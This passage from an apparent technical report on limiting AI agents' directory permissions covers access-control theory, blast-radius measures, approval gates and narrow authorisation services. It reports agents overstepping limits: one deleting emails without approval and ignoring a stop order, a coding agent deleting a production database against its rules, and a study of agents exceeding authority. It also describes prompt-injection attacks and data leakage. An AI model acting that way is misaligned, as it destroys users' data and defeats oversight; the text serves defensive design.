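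A right "leaks" if a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right. No algorithm can answer this for every system. The proof uses commands that imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each row represents a square on the machine's tape, and ownership links the rows in order. Other rights record the symbol in each square, the machine's position and its current state. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every machine.

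The simulated tape gets longer when a command creates a new row, so unlimited creation is part of the difficulty. If no command can create anything, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed can probably grow exponentially with the size of the table. Banning deletion instead leaves the problem undecidable in general, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides.

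Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is to solve.

A company can still analyse its own directory. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every system, and Harrison and colleagues point out that a particular system may still be decidable. The four-step search also simplifies the problem by ignoring deletions, and it can use a single stand-in node for all the new groups an agent might create. These shortcuts can cause false alarms, but the search won't miss a real path as long as the edges are complete and their conditions only require things to be present. A block that somebody can remove, such as a group's membership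 in a restricted unit, needs its own edge from whoever can remove it.

Harrison and colleagues also suggest removing trusted people from the table before asking whether a right can leak. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, since the owner could hand it out. This advice carries over well to directories, where a Global Administrator could give the company's agent any permission, but that is no reason to count the whole directory as within the agent's reach.

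### Take-grant, a model that a program can solve

Researchers responded to the 1976 result by looking for narrower models. In the take-grant model, described by Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, rights are labels on the edges of a graph, and only four rules can change it:

- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
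- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- Create: x can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: x can delete its own rights over y.

An algorithm can determine, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether x can ever obtain a given right, even though the model allows the creation of unlimited new nodes. If every node is an active user and they all cooperate, x can obtain a right whenever a chain of take and grant edges connects x to somebody who has it, whichever way the edges point.

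Snyder also analysed theft, in which nobody who starts with the right agrees to grant it. The thief can still acquire the right if they can obtain the take right over someone who holds it. A holder may help by passing on some other right, which Snyder allows for because users can be "duped into participating". An agent that follows a planted instruction is duped in much the same way.

Directories only partly resemble the take-grant model. Resetting someone's password is much like taking, because it gives access to everything the account can do. Adding someone to a group is less like granting, because the company's agent can let people into an application that it can't use itself, which the grant rule doesn't allow. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concluded that, with suitable extensions, the model can be used to find security flaws in existing systems.

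Snyder calls the cooperation that a transfer needs "conspiracy" and measures it by the number of users who have to act. Suppose a company has one agent that creates accounts for new employees and another that adds existing users to groups. The accounts the first agent creates have no access to applications, and the second agent can't create accounts. Together they can produce a new account with access to 90 applications. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the general point that applying least privilege to each agent separately doesn't account for what interacting agents can do together. If agents can send each other requests, the reviewer should put all their credentials in R at the start.

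### What the graph leaves out

A graph of one directory shows only the permissions recorded in that directory. Suppose one of the 90 applications is a helpdesk tool that resets passwords using its own directory credential. The graph shows that the agent can give people access to the tool, but not that those people can then reset passwords, because that rule is in the tool's settings. The reviewer has to find out what each important application allows its users to do and add those edges by hand.

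Okta can also import groups from Active Directory, so someone who can edit an imported group there can change who belongs to the Okta group without having any rights in Okta. SpecterOps lists the Active Directory identifiers that Okta keeps for these groups, which a reviewer can use to connect the Active Directory and Okta graphs.

Repair and recovery also create paths that an ordinary list of permissions may not show. In a protocol that Wu and colleagues analysed, the normal route to a protected action needed five separately controlled parts to cooperate, but a route that included replacing a certificate needed only three. In Entra, owners can restore a deleted role-assignable group within 30 days, as Microsoft notes, so deleting a dangerous group doesn't close the path immediately. Anyone who can replace the agent's own secret can act as the agent, and the reviewer can find those people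 by running the search backwards from the agent.

A graph may also lack an edge because the vendor never clearly documented it. Microsoft's page on adding members doesn't cover the app-only behaviour that Carl_Karawani noticed, so a graph drawn only from that page would give an agent that owns Finance-Reports no edge to the group.

Vendors also change what their permissions do. SpecterOps expects that any Graph permission could become more powerful. A credential with that permission would then reach more, even if the company's groups and the agent's grant stayed the same.

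## Limiting how much one call can change

Two credentials can affect the same people but differ in how fast a mistake spreads. Deleting the All-Staff group takes one call, while removing its 5,000 members one at a time takes 5,000 calls, and somebody may notice after the first few dozen.

One-call damage measures this difference. For a call c, let n(c) be the number of people whose access the call changes, whether they gain access or lose it. The one-call damage of a grant F is the largest such number among the calls that F allows within its object scope:

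d(F) = the maximum of n(c), over all calls c that F allows

The measure depends on the directory as well as the grant. If Finance-Reports grows from 40 members to 400, a credential that can delete the group can affect ten times as many people, even though the credential hasn't changed. The measure also ignores who those people are, so locking out the only person who can run payroll counts the same as locking out anyone else.

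### From one member to the whole company

Removing a member is the smallest change. The request names one group and one user, so n(c) = 1.

Adding members can affect more people at once. Okta accepts one user per request. Entra accepts up to 20 and, according to Microsoft, adds none of them if the request contains an error. In Google Workspace, each request adds one member, but that member can be another group. According to Google's *Directory API* page on limits and quotas, the added group's members may take up to ten minutes to appear in the parent group.

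If the invented company used Google, its agent could therefore let 4,960 more people into Finance-Reports by adding All-Staff to it. For a credential that can only add and remove members, d is 1 in Okta, 20 in Entra and 4,960 in Google. (The Entra figure is for access to applications, which nested groups don't receive.)

Removing a group's application assignment ends access for every member who has no other route to the application. For Finance-Reports, that could be 40 people. The removal doesn't change the member list, so an administrator who checks only the list will find nothing wrong.

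Changing the rule of an automatically filled group can affect even more people. Suppose a rule selects everyone whose department is "Finance". If the agent misspells the department, it removes everyone from the group, and if it writes a condition that every account meets, it adds all 5,000 users. The request contains one line of text and no names, so it doesn't show how many people the change will affect.

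In Okta, an administrator who deletes a group rule chooses whether to keep or remove the people it added, and Okta says nobody can undo that choice. Deactivating the rule is safer because existing members stay and the rule only stops adding new ones.

Deleting a group takes away everything it gave its members. Okta's OAuth permission `okta.groups.manage` lets an agent remove one member or delete the group, so the agent's administrator role has to exclude deletion. For Entra, Practical 365 describes how a faulty script with `Group.ReadWrite.All` could delete hundreds of groups when its author meant to delete one.

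The next table compares four credentials in Entra. It gives losses and gains separately, and d is the larger of the two.

| Credential | Most people one call can lock out | Most people one call can let into Finance-Reports |
|---|---|---|
| App-only Group.ReadWrite.All | 5,000, by deleting All-Staff | 4,960, by giving the group a rule that every account meets |
| Groups Administrator on a unit that contains only Finance-Reports | 40, by deleting the group | 4,960, in the same way |
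| Custom role on that unit, for changing members only | 1 | 20 |
| A right to remove one named member | 1 | 0 |

Restricting the credential to Finance-Reports limits removals to 40 people but doesn't limit additions. The custom role is much safer for both removals and additions. None of the three directories has a built-in permission for removing only one named member, so the company would have to enforce that limit in its own program.

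### Several calls in one message

Entra and Google also let a program combine several requests into one message, called a batch. Microsoft allows up to 20 requests per batch (*Combine multiple HTTP requests using JSON batching*), and Google allows up to 1,000 (*Sending Batch Requests*). A single Google batch could therefore hold the requests to delete all 800 of the invented company's groups.

It makes sense to count every request inside a batch as a separate call. Both vendors do this when they apply their usage limits, and Entra also checks the caller's rights for each request. Microsoft's sample batch of five requests includes one to delete a group. In the sample reply, that request fails because the caller lacks the necessary rights, while two harmless requests succeed.

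The batch as a whole still returns status 200, the usual code for success, which here means only that Entra could read the message. An agent that checks only this status will report that all five requests worked. If the company's filter blocks DELETE requests but doesn't look inside batches, the deletion gets through because the batch itself is a POST request.

### Rate and time

Small calls add up. If an agent makes r calls a minute and the company needs t minutes to stop it, the number of people affected is at most

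min(d · r · t, N)

where N is the number of people in the object scope. For removals, N is the number of current members. For additions, it is the number of people who could still join.

Suppose the agent starts removing members of Finance-Reports one at a time, at ten a minute, and the company stops it after half an hour. The product is 1 · 10 · 30 = 300, but the group has only 40 members, so the total damage is at most 40 removals.

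| What the agent does by mistake | d | r | t | d · r · t | N | Most people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes members of Finance-Reports one by one | 1 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 40 | 40 |
| Removes members of any group one by one | 1 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Adds people to Finance-Reports, 20 per request | 20 | 10 | 30 | 6,000 | 4,960 | 4,960 |
| Deletes groups, including All-Staff | 5,000 | 10 | 30 | 1,500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

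The formula shows which limit is worth improving. When the agent is emptying Finance-Reports, stopping it after 15 minutes is no better than stopping it after 30, because the group is empty after four minutes. A slower rate would help. If the agent could remove only one person every three minutes, it would remove ten people in half an hour. This limit would hardly affect an agent that normally makes a few changes a week. When the agent can delete All-Staff, neither rate nor response time matters, because the first call may do all the damage.

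The vendors' rate limits are far too high to contain the damage an agent could do. Google allows 30 removals of group members per second across a domain, and customers can't adjust that limit. At that rate, an agent could empty Finance-Reports in under two seconds and All-Staff in less than three minutes. At the permitted five deletions per second, it could delete all 5,000 user accounts in about 17 minutes.

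Google says these limits protect its infrastructure. It recommends that a program that exceeds one wait and try again, so an agent that follows this advice will slow down a little but continue making the same mistake.

The response time t is also easy to underestimate. It includes the time until somebody notices the problem, the time they need to withdraw the agent's rights, and the time left before its access token expires. If an administrator withdraws the rights after 30 minutes but the token works for another hour, t is 90 minutes. Microsoft recommends that companies have a fast way to shut an agent down that also invalidates its tokens, and that they practise using it.

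### Counting people before a change

A count can catch a large change before it happens. The check works like this:

1. Work out how many people the proposed change would affect.
2. Add the number of people whose access the agent has already changed that day.
3. If the total is within a threshold, make the change.
4. If it isn't, stop and ask a person.

The second step is needed because an agent could otherwise remove all 40 members of Finance-Reports in 40 separate calls, each of which would pass because it affects only one person. The program that keeps the total also has to handle one request at a time. If two requests arrive together and both read the same total, both may pass even though the limit allowed only one of them.

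A fixed threshold doesn't suit every group. A threshold of 50 people would stop the agent from deleting All-Staff but allow it to empty Finance-Reports. The company could set the threshold at 50 people or a tenth of the group, whichever is smaller, which would be four people for Finance-Reports.

### Why the agent can't do its own check

Telling the agent to count its changes first and ask when there are many doesn't limit how many it can make, because it may forget or ignore the instruction. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox, which was much larger, the agent started deleting emails without approval.

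The agent had apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed all that mail to fit its working memory. It continued after Yue told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. A credential that allowed reading mail but not deleting it would have made both the lost instruction and the slow response harmless.

SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate for directory work could be quite different, but it would have to be far lower before a company could rely on an agent to stay within its authority on its own.

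The check therefore belongs in a separate program that holds the credential for changing the directory. The agent sends its proposed change to that program and doesn't have that credential. If it did, it could skip the check and call the directory directly.

### How a count can let the wrong change through

Suppose the invented company asks its agent to delete empty groups. The checking program reads each group's member count and allows the deletion if it is zero. This can go wrong in several ways, even though it looks very safe.

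A group that looks empty may still have members. A count of direct users in Regional-Offices returns 0, although 4,800 people belong to the groups inside it. Hidden membership can also make a group look empty. The program should count members of every type, at every level of nesting, using a credential that lets it read hidden members.

The count may be out of date. If an administrator has just added 200 people to a new project group, the index behind Entra's count may still return 0. In Google Workspace, the delay for nested groups can cause the same error for up to ten minutes.

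The group may also change after the check. For example, the program reads a correct count of 0 at 02:00, an administrator adds 200 people at 02:01, and the deletion goes through at 02:02.

Putting the count and the deletion in one batch doesn't close this gap. Google may carry out the requests in a batch in any order. Entra lets a program specify that one request should run only if another succeeds, but a count request succeeds whatever number it returns, so something outside the batch still has to compare the numbers.

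Some web interfaces let a caller attach a version marker to a change, so that the server refuses the change if the object no longer matches that version. Google's batch guide shows such a marker in an example about a fictional farm. The company would have to test whether a group's marker changes when its membership does.

A simpler remedy is for the program to check each group twice, a day apart, and leave alone any group that somebody has changed recently. Okta makes this easier because each group's record shows when its membership last changed. For removals, the program can avoid the problem by accepting only a list of named people. Anyone who joins the group after the check keeps their access because they aren't on the list.

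### Limits on accidental mass deletion

Microsoft already applies thresholds of this kind to its synchronisation tools, which copy users and groups from one system to another. Such a tool compares the two systems and counts the pending deletions before it makes any. In an example from Microsoft, the tool holds back a job's 100 pending deletions because the threshold is 50.

Entra's provisioning service, which manages people's accounts in connected applications, has a similar setting. An administrator switches on "Prevent accidental deletions" and chooses a deletion threshold. Microsoft says that when a job reaches the threshold, the service quarantines the job and sends an email. An administrator can then allow or reject the deletions.

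These settings apply to synchronisation jobs, so they wouldn't stop an agent from deleting All-Staff by calling Microsoft Graph directly. If that happened, the provisioning threshold might still stop the service from deleting thousands of accounts in an application that All-Staff gave access to.

The protection against accidental deletion in Entra Cloud Sync, one of the synchronisation tools, also has a gap. Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention* cautions that for groups copied to Entra, the feature only prevents deletion of the group itself. It would presumably not stop a mistake that removed every member but left the group in place.

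### Asking a person

Microsoft recommends additional approval for an agent's high-impact actions, such as deletions, exports and privilege changes. It also suggests giving the agent extra rights only while a particular job needs them. The company's agent could normally have only read access, and receive the right to change Finance-Reports for ten minutes after someone approves a request.

Approval works best if the request gives the consequences in numbers. An approver learns very little from "Delete group 7f3a?", but most people would stop at "Delete All-Staff, which has 5,000 members?" For a smaller change, the request can list the people by name. The approval should apply only to that list and expire soon, so that the agent can't use it later on a group with different members.

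The threshold should be high enough that approval requests are rare. If the agent makes two or three ordinary changes a week and each needs approval, the approver will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. With a threshold of four people, only unusual changes would need approval.

### What the company can restore

A mistake matters less if somebody can reverse it, and here the three directories differ a good deal.

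Entra keeps a deleted Microsoft 365 group or cloud security group for 30 days, and customers can't change that period. It doesn't keep deleted distribution groups, which serve as mailing lists. According to Microsoft, owners can restore their own groups, and several kinds of administrator can restore any group except some highly privileged ones. A group with files or a SharePoint site can take up to 24 hours to restore fully.

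Office 365 for IT Pros' *A Brief History of Soft-Deleted Entra ID Groups* (2025) dates the first preview of soft deletion for security groups to late October 2025, so older advice about these groups may be wrong. Microsoft (2025) announced that members have no access through a security group while it is deleted, and that restoring the group brings back its settings, owners and members. Before relying on this, the company should delete and restore a test group and check that its application assignments work again.

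An administrator can also delete a group permanently before the 30 days are up. An agent's credential should never include that right, because an agent trying to finish a clean-up might use it.

Okta has no built-in way to restore a deleted group, so an administrator has to create a new one and set it up again. Google's *Delete a group from your organization* likewise warns that nobody can restore a deleted group.

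| | Microsoft Entra ID | Okta | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members added per request | Up to 20 | 1 | 1, which can be a whole group |
| Requests per batch | 20 | None listed for groups | 1,000 |
| Deleted group | Restorable for 30 days, except distribution groups | Not restorable | Not restorable |
| Deleted user | Restorable for 30 days | Not restorable | Restorable for 20 days |

Google's *Restore a recently deleted user* gives the figure for Google's users. An administrator who has recovered a deleted colleague's account may wrongly assume that groups work the same way.

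Small changes can be harder to reverse than large ones. Microsoft's *Recoverability Overview* (2026) lists users, groups and applications among the things that go to Entra's recycle bin, but not individual memberships or application assignments. If the agent deletes Finance-Reports, an administrator can restore the group with its 40 members. But if the agent removes the members one by one, the recycle bin has nothing to restore, and somebody has to work out from the audit log who belonged to the group.

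The checking program can solve this by saving the member list before each change. The list for Finance-Reports has 40 identifiers, and even the one for All-Staff would fit in a small file. The program can also save the list of applications assigned to a group and the text of a rule, which are small too.

Reversing a mistaken change doesn't undo all its effects. If All-Staff is missing for three hours, 5,000 people may each lose that much working time. When the mistake is an addition, the company can remove the extra people in minutes, but they will still know what they read in the financial reports.

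### A production database deleted in one call

One of the best-documented incidents involves a hosting service rather than a directory, but the credential problem is the same. In April 2026, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found a credential mismatch while working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume that held the production database.

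Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, without realising that it could also delete volumes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

A few days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. By then Railway had recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab confirmed that the token covered everything in the customer's account.

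Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Even a token for one environment might not have helped, since the domain names and the database may well have been in the same environment. A permission that covered only domain names would have stopped the deletion.

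A delay would also have helped. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests. Neither a limit on the rate of calls nor a quick response would have helped, because there was only one call and it finished in nine seconds.

The agent was also given written rules against destructive commands, but they didn't stop it. Afterwards it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

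Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type the name, and it can also approve by email if it can read the approver's inbox. The company therefore has to choose a channel that the agent can't access.

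## Using a narrow service or a per-task permission where the directory offers nothing small enough

The invented company's first request only required the agent to report that Finance-Reports has 40 members. Entra has no permission that limits an agent to reading the member count of one group. GroupMember.Read.All lets the agent read the member lists of all 800 groups, and even a custom role scoped to an administrative unit lets it fetch the 40 members' identifiers. Similarly, any role that lets the agent remove one particular member also lets it remove the other 39.

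The company can put its own small program between the agent and the directory, or use a system that authorises each task separately. One developer can build the program now, but per-task authorisation systems are mostly still research.

### A service that returns one number

A narrow service holds the directory credential and offers the agent only a few fixed operations. For the member count, the company could build it like this:

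1. An administrator registers the service as its own application and grants it app-only GroupMember.Read.All. The agent gets no rights in the directory, only a credential for calling the service.
2. The developer gives the service a list with one entry, which links the short name "finance-reports" to the group's identifier.
3. The agent sends the short name. The service checks which agent is calling and whether that agent may use the name, and refuses anything else.
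4. The service sends the count request to Microsoft Graph, using the identifier from its own list.
5. It checks that the reply is a whole number and returns only that number and the time. If something goes wrong, it returns an error, never a zero.

In step 4, the service shouldn't copy the agent's text into the web address, because an agent could add a few characters after an identifier and turn the count into a different request.

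The service shouldn't accept filters either, because an agent can use them to work out hidden data. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a larger service of this kind that hid email addresses from the agent. In one trial, the agent asked how many records matched pieces of a hidden address. Two matched "@partner", and one each matched "yara" and "singh". A service that counted the members of Finance-Reports whose names begin with a given letter would leak the member list in the same way.

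Even the plain count reveals a little about who is in the group, though most companies can accept that. If it drops from 40 to 39 on the day a colleague leaves, that colleague was probably a member.

### A service that removes one named member

The design depends on who chooses the name. If the agent can send any of the 40 names, it can empty the group in 40 calls. A safer version takes the name from a person:

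1. The owner of Finance-Reports fills in a form that the agent can't edit: remove Ana Ruiz, valid until Friday at 18:00. The service stores this as request 17, with the identifiers of the user and the group.
2. The agent does its part of the job, such as checking that Ana has handed over the monthly report, and then sends the number 17.
3. The service checks that this agent may use request 17, that it hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
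4. The service marks the request as used and removes Ana from the group.

The custom role on the unit that contains Finance-Reports gives this service enough access without GroupMember.ReadWrite.All, so someone who breaks into the service can change one group instead of 800. The role's read permissions might also replace GroupMember.Read.All in the counting service. The published tests of the role covered listing members but not requesting a count, so the company should test a count before making that change.

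| Task | Worst the agent can do with its own directory credential | Worst it can do through the service |
|---|---|---|
| Report the count | Copy the member lists of all 800 groups, with GroupMember.Read.All | Learn one number, or report it wrongly |
| Remove Ana Ruiz | Remove all 40 members and add any of the other 4,960 users, with the custom role | Remove Ana too early, or not at all |

Sometimes the company wants the agent to decide whom to remove, so nobody can fill in the form beforehand. The service can then accept any current member but stop after, say, two removals a day. If the agent were tricked, two people would lose access before somebody had a chance to notice. Surapani and colleagues count such limits on totals among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

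A narrow service is most useful where the directory can't confine a credential at all. In Google Workspace, a role for changing members covers all 800 groups, so the service is the only way to limit the agent to one group. It also suits a company that insists on using Entra's agent identities, because Microsoft doesn't let those identities have the permissions that change groups.

### The confused deputy

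The service now holds a credential that the company didn't want to give the agent, and anyone who can get the service to act benefits from that credential. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who shouldn't have it. Norman Hardy described it in a 1988 article.

Suppose the company's travel-booking agent can also reach the removal service, and sends it the number 17. Entra receives a valid request from a service that may change Finance-Reports, so it removes Ana. Entra can't detect the mistake because it receives no information about the travel agent, and its audit log will show that the service made the change. So the service has to check the caller itself and keep its own record of who requested what.

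The narrow service has to identify the caller by something the caller can't choose, such as a token issued separately to each agent. A request field in which the caller names itself as the finance agent is worthless as proof of identity. Millstone and colleagues require identification by something the caller can't choose in their design.

Checking which agent is calling doesn't help if a permitted agent has read a planted instruction, so the service also has to check the values in the request. Developers can't count on their tools to do that. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which operations an agent may call, but none checks by default whether the values the model fills in are allowed. In a demonstration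 with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a request to send payouts to an attacker's account. A separate checker with a fixed list of accounts refused the same request.

A developer who gives an agent a `remove_member` operation in one of these toolkits therefore gets no check on which member it removes, unless they write one. People also have to set the list of allowed values. If an agent could add groups to the list, the planted email with instructions to empty All-Staff could also include an instruction to add All-Staff to the list first.

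The checker blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that kept adapting its attack. It allowed all ten legitimate requests, though ten is very few. The checker is a short program that only approves or refuses requests, but an early version still let through a payment whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number"), because NaN isn't greater than any limit.

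### How a larger service performed

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested their service on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests. The service keeps the credential away from the agent, narrows the agent's requests and removes protected data from the replies. They ran four models on 71 tasks, for a total of 3,621 trials across all the set-ups. They mainly compared agents that had only written rules about protected data with agents that had the same rules plus the service.

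| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and the service |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data leaked to the agent or into its answer, or a forbidden change went through | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked, allowed or not | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did allowed work without a leak or forbidden change | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The fall from 79.1% to 60.9% counts as failures the ten tasks that the service was meant to refuse and the two it was meant to hold for approval. Agents completed 90% of the tasks that were meant to pass through unchanged, but there were only five of these, so the experiment can't show how often such a service would obstruct ordinary work.

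With the written rules, agents repeated a protected value in 3.7% of answers, compared with 27.5% without the rules. But protected data still reached them in 52.1% of trials, down only slightly from 55.1%. For the invented company, this is a good reason to have the service return just the total instead of sending the agent the member list and telling it to mention only the total.

Removing a value doesn't always keep it secret, though. In four trials, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the service had removed. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the usual pattern of addresses.

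### Why an ordinary permission can't name Ana Ruiz

An OAuth permission names a kind of operation but cannot specify the arguments, which are the values used in a particular call. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send 100 dollars to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, so a user who agrees lets the agent send any amount to anyone.

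Defining more permissions wouldn't solve this. The invented company's directory would need eight million to cover every possible change, with one for adding and one for removing each of 5,000 users in each of 800 groups. Some arguments also aren't known in advance, because they depend on what the agent finds during the task.

Two internet standards let OAuth carry more detail. The first is rich authorization requests, which Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define as a structured description that a program sends with its request for a token. If a directory supported it, the agent could ask for this:

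```
{
  "type": "group_membership",
  "actions": ["remove_member"],
  "identifier": "Finance-Reports",
  "member": "Ana Ruiz"
}
```

The standard supplies the fields `type`, `actions` and `identifier`. The type "group_membership" and the field `member` are made up, since each service defines its own. The server that issues tokens prompts the user to approve the details, and the directory then enforces them. The server must reject any request containing a field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

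When a program lists several values in the standard's common fields within one description, it asks for every combination of them. If it asks in one description to read and write contacts and photos, it gets all four combinations. To read only contacts and write only photos, it has to send two descriptions. An agent that asked in one description to count and remove members in Finance-Reports and All-Staff could get the right to remove people from both.

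An approver also can't rely on software to determine which of two such requests is smaller. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare them, because the fields mean different things in different services. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft addition to the standard, notes that the standard also doesn't define how a service should describe its types to programs, so developers have to agree on this separately.

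The second standard, *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines token exchange. A service that receives a token from a caller can trade it for a new one to use with another system. In the standard's example, the new token works only for a single backend service and lasts one minute. Token exchange helps with the confused deputy problem because the narrow service can act with the rights of the person who made the request instead of its own.

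The new token can name both the person and the service acting for them, which the standard calls delegation, or only the person, which it calls impersonation. Delegation is better for an audit log because impersonation makes the service indistinguishable from the person. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, says there is still no consistent way to record such relationships across different kinds of token.

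The exchange doesn't tie the two tokens together, so cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second. It also doesn't help with the nightly count, where no user is present to supply a token. Both standards also depend on the directory, so the company can't add a field for Ana Ruiz to Entra's permissions on its own.

### PAuth: turning a task into exact permissions

Sharma and colleagues designed a system called PAuth, in which the user's own description of the task becomes the authorisation. Their main example involves two banks:

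1. The user signs this task: if the balance of my Citi credit card is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account.
2. The agent passes the signed text to both banks. At each bank, a language model translates it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary code, with no model involved, works out from that program which call the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance is over 1,000 dollars. The paper calls this description a slice.
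4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed "envelope", which also records where the number came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, does the calculation itself and allows the payment.

If the agent tries to pay 301 dollars, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user. It doesn't matter whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

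In a directory that used PAuth, an agent given the task "remove Ana Ruiz from Finance-Reports" could make that removal and no other. The company wouldn't have to write a separate operation for every kind of job, which the narrow service requires.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that didn't belong to the tasks, by changing amounts or recipients, calling other operations or skipping conditions. PAuth stopped all 634. It allowed 71 of the tasks as originally worded, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones, for example by changing "add her to the necessary channels" to "add her to the 'general' and 'random' channels".

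The perfect score therefore depends on someone having already decided what the task means. When a value was missing, PAuth correctly asked the user, but it was designed to avoid such interruptions. PAuth also assumes that users write unambiguous tasks and review each one carefully before signing.

They argue that a wrong translation will nearly always cause an unnecessary question rather than a breach, because a faulty rule is very unlikely to contain an attacker's account number by chance. This is convincing for bank accounts but less so for directories. Suppose the owner signs "remove everyone who has left the finance team", and the model reads this as everyone whose department isn't Finance. The rule would then match people who belong in the group, such as two auditors, and the directory would let the agent remove them.

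PAuth also has practical drawbacks. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, and every server involved has to do its own translation. Each connected server also sees the whole task, so "remove Ana Ruiz, whom we are dismissing on Friday" would reach systems that don't need that information. And an agent might replay an approved call in a later session unless the server keeps sessions apart. If the company had put Ana back in the group by then, she could lose her access again.

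For services that don't adopt PAuth, the researchers suggest a trusted program that holds the ordinary OAuth tokens and does the checking. The program is a narrow service whose rules change with each task, and the company has to protect it just as carefully.

### MiniScope: calculating a small set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the ordinary permissions and automate the choice between them. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope looks up which permissions allow each call and solves a small optimisation problem:

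minimise the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all permissions v,

so that every planned call has at least one chosen permission that covers it. Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses the permission and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that the permission allows.

The user then sees the result and can refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or always. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials and checks each call before passing it on, so it is also a service between the agent and the directory. These checks added 1% to 6% to the running time, not counting the time users took to answer.

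Counting operations can lead to a poor choice. In the earlier toy directory, MiniScope's formula would pick AppAssigner over DirectoryReader because AppAssigner allows two operations instead of three, even though it can open an application to all 5,000 users. A company could give AppAssigner a higher weight, since the method works with any weights. Xu notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best answer is the only one.

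The ranking also does not account for which objects a permission covers. For Google Calendar, MiniScope ranks permission to read events only on calendars the user owns as broader than permission to read events in general, because the first allows more operations.

MiniScope is good at finding permission requests that are plainly too broad. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, they found six that requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

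But MiniScope can't choose a permission that doesn't exist. To remove Ana through Entra's Graph permissions, it would have to propose GroupMember.ReadWrite.All or something larger. Once the user had allowed that for a session, the agent could remove anybody from any of the 800 groups. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from making the same call with different arguments.

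### PRISM: learning what the agent needs from trials

A plan or a log of past calls may include more than the agent needed. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) test which tools a task needs by removing some of the agent's tools, running the task in a resettable test environment and checking whether it still succeeds. A model trained on these trials predicts the results for combinations of tools they didn't try. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles and chooses a small set of tools for each role.

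In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. The agent used a command-line tool in 31% of runs, so a method based on past use would have kept it. When PRISM removed the tool, the agent still finished by reading copies of the logs in cloud storage. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files.

The main tests covered 325 tasks and 160 tools:

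| Measure | All tools | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available to the agent | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
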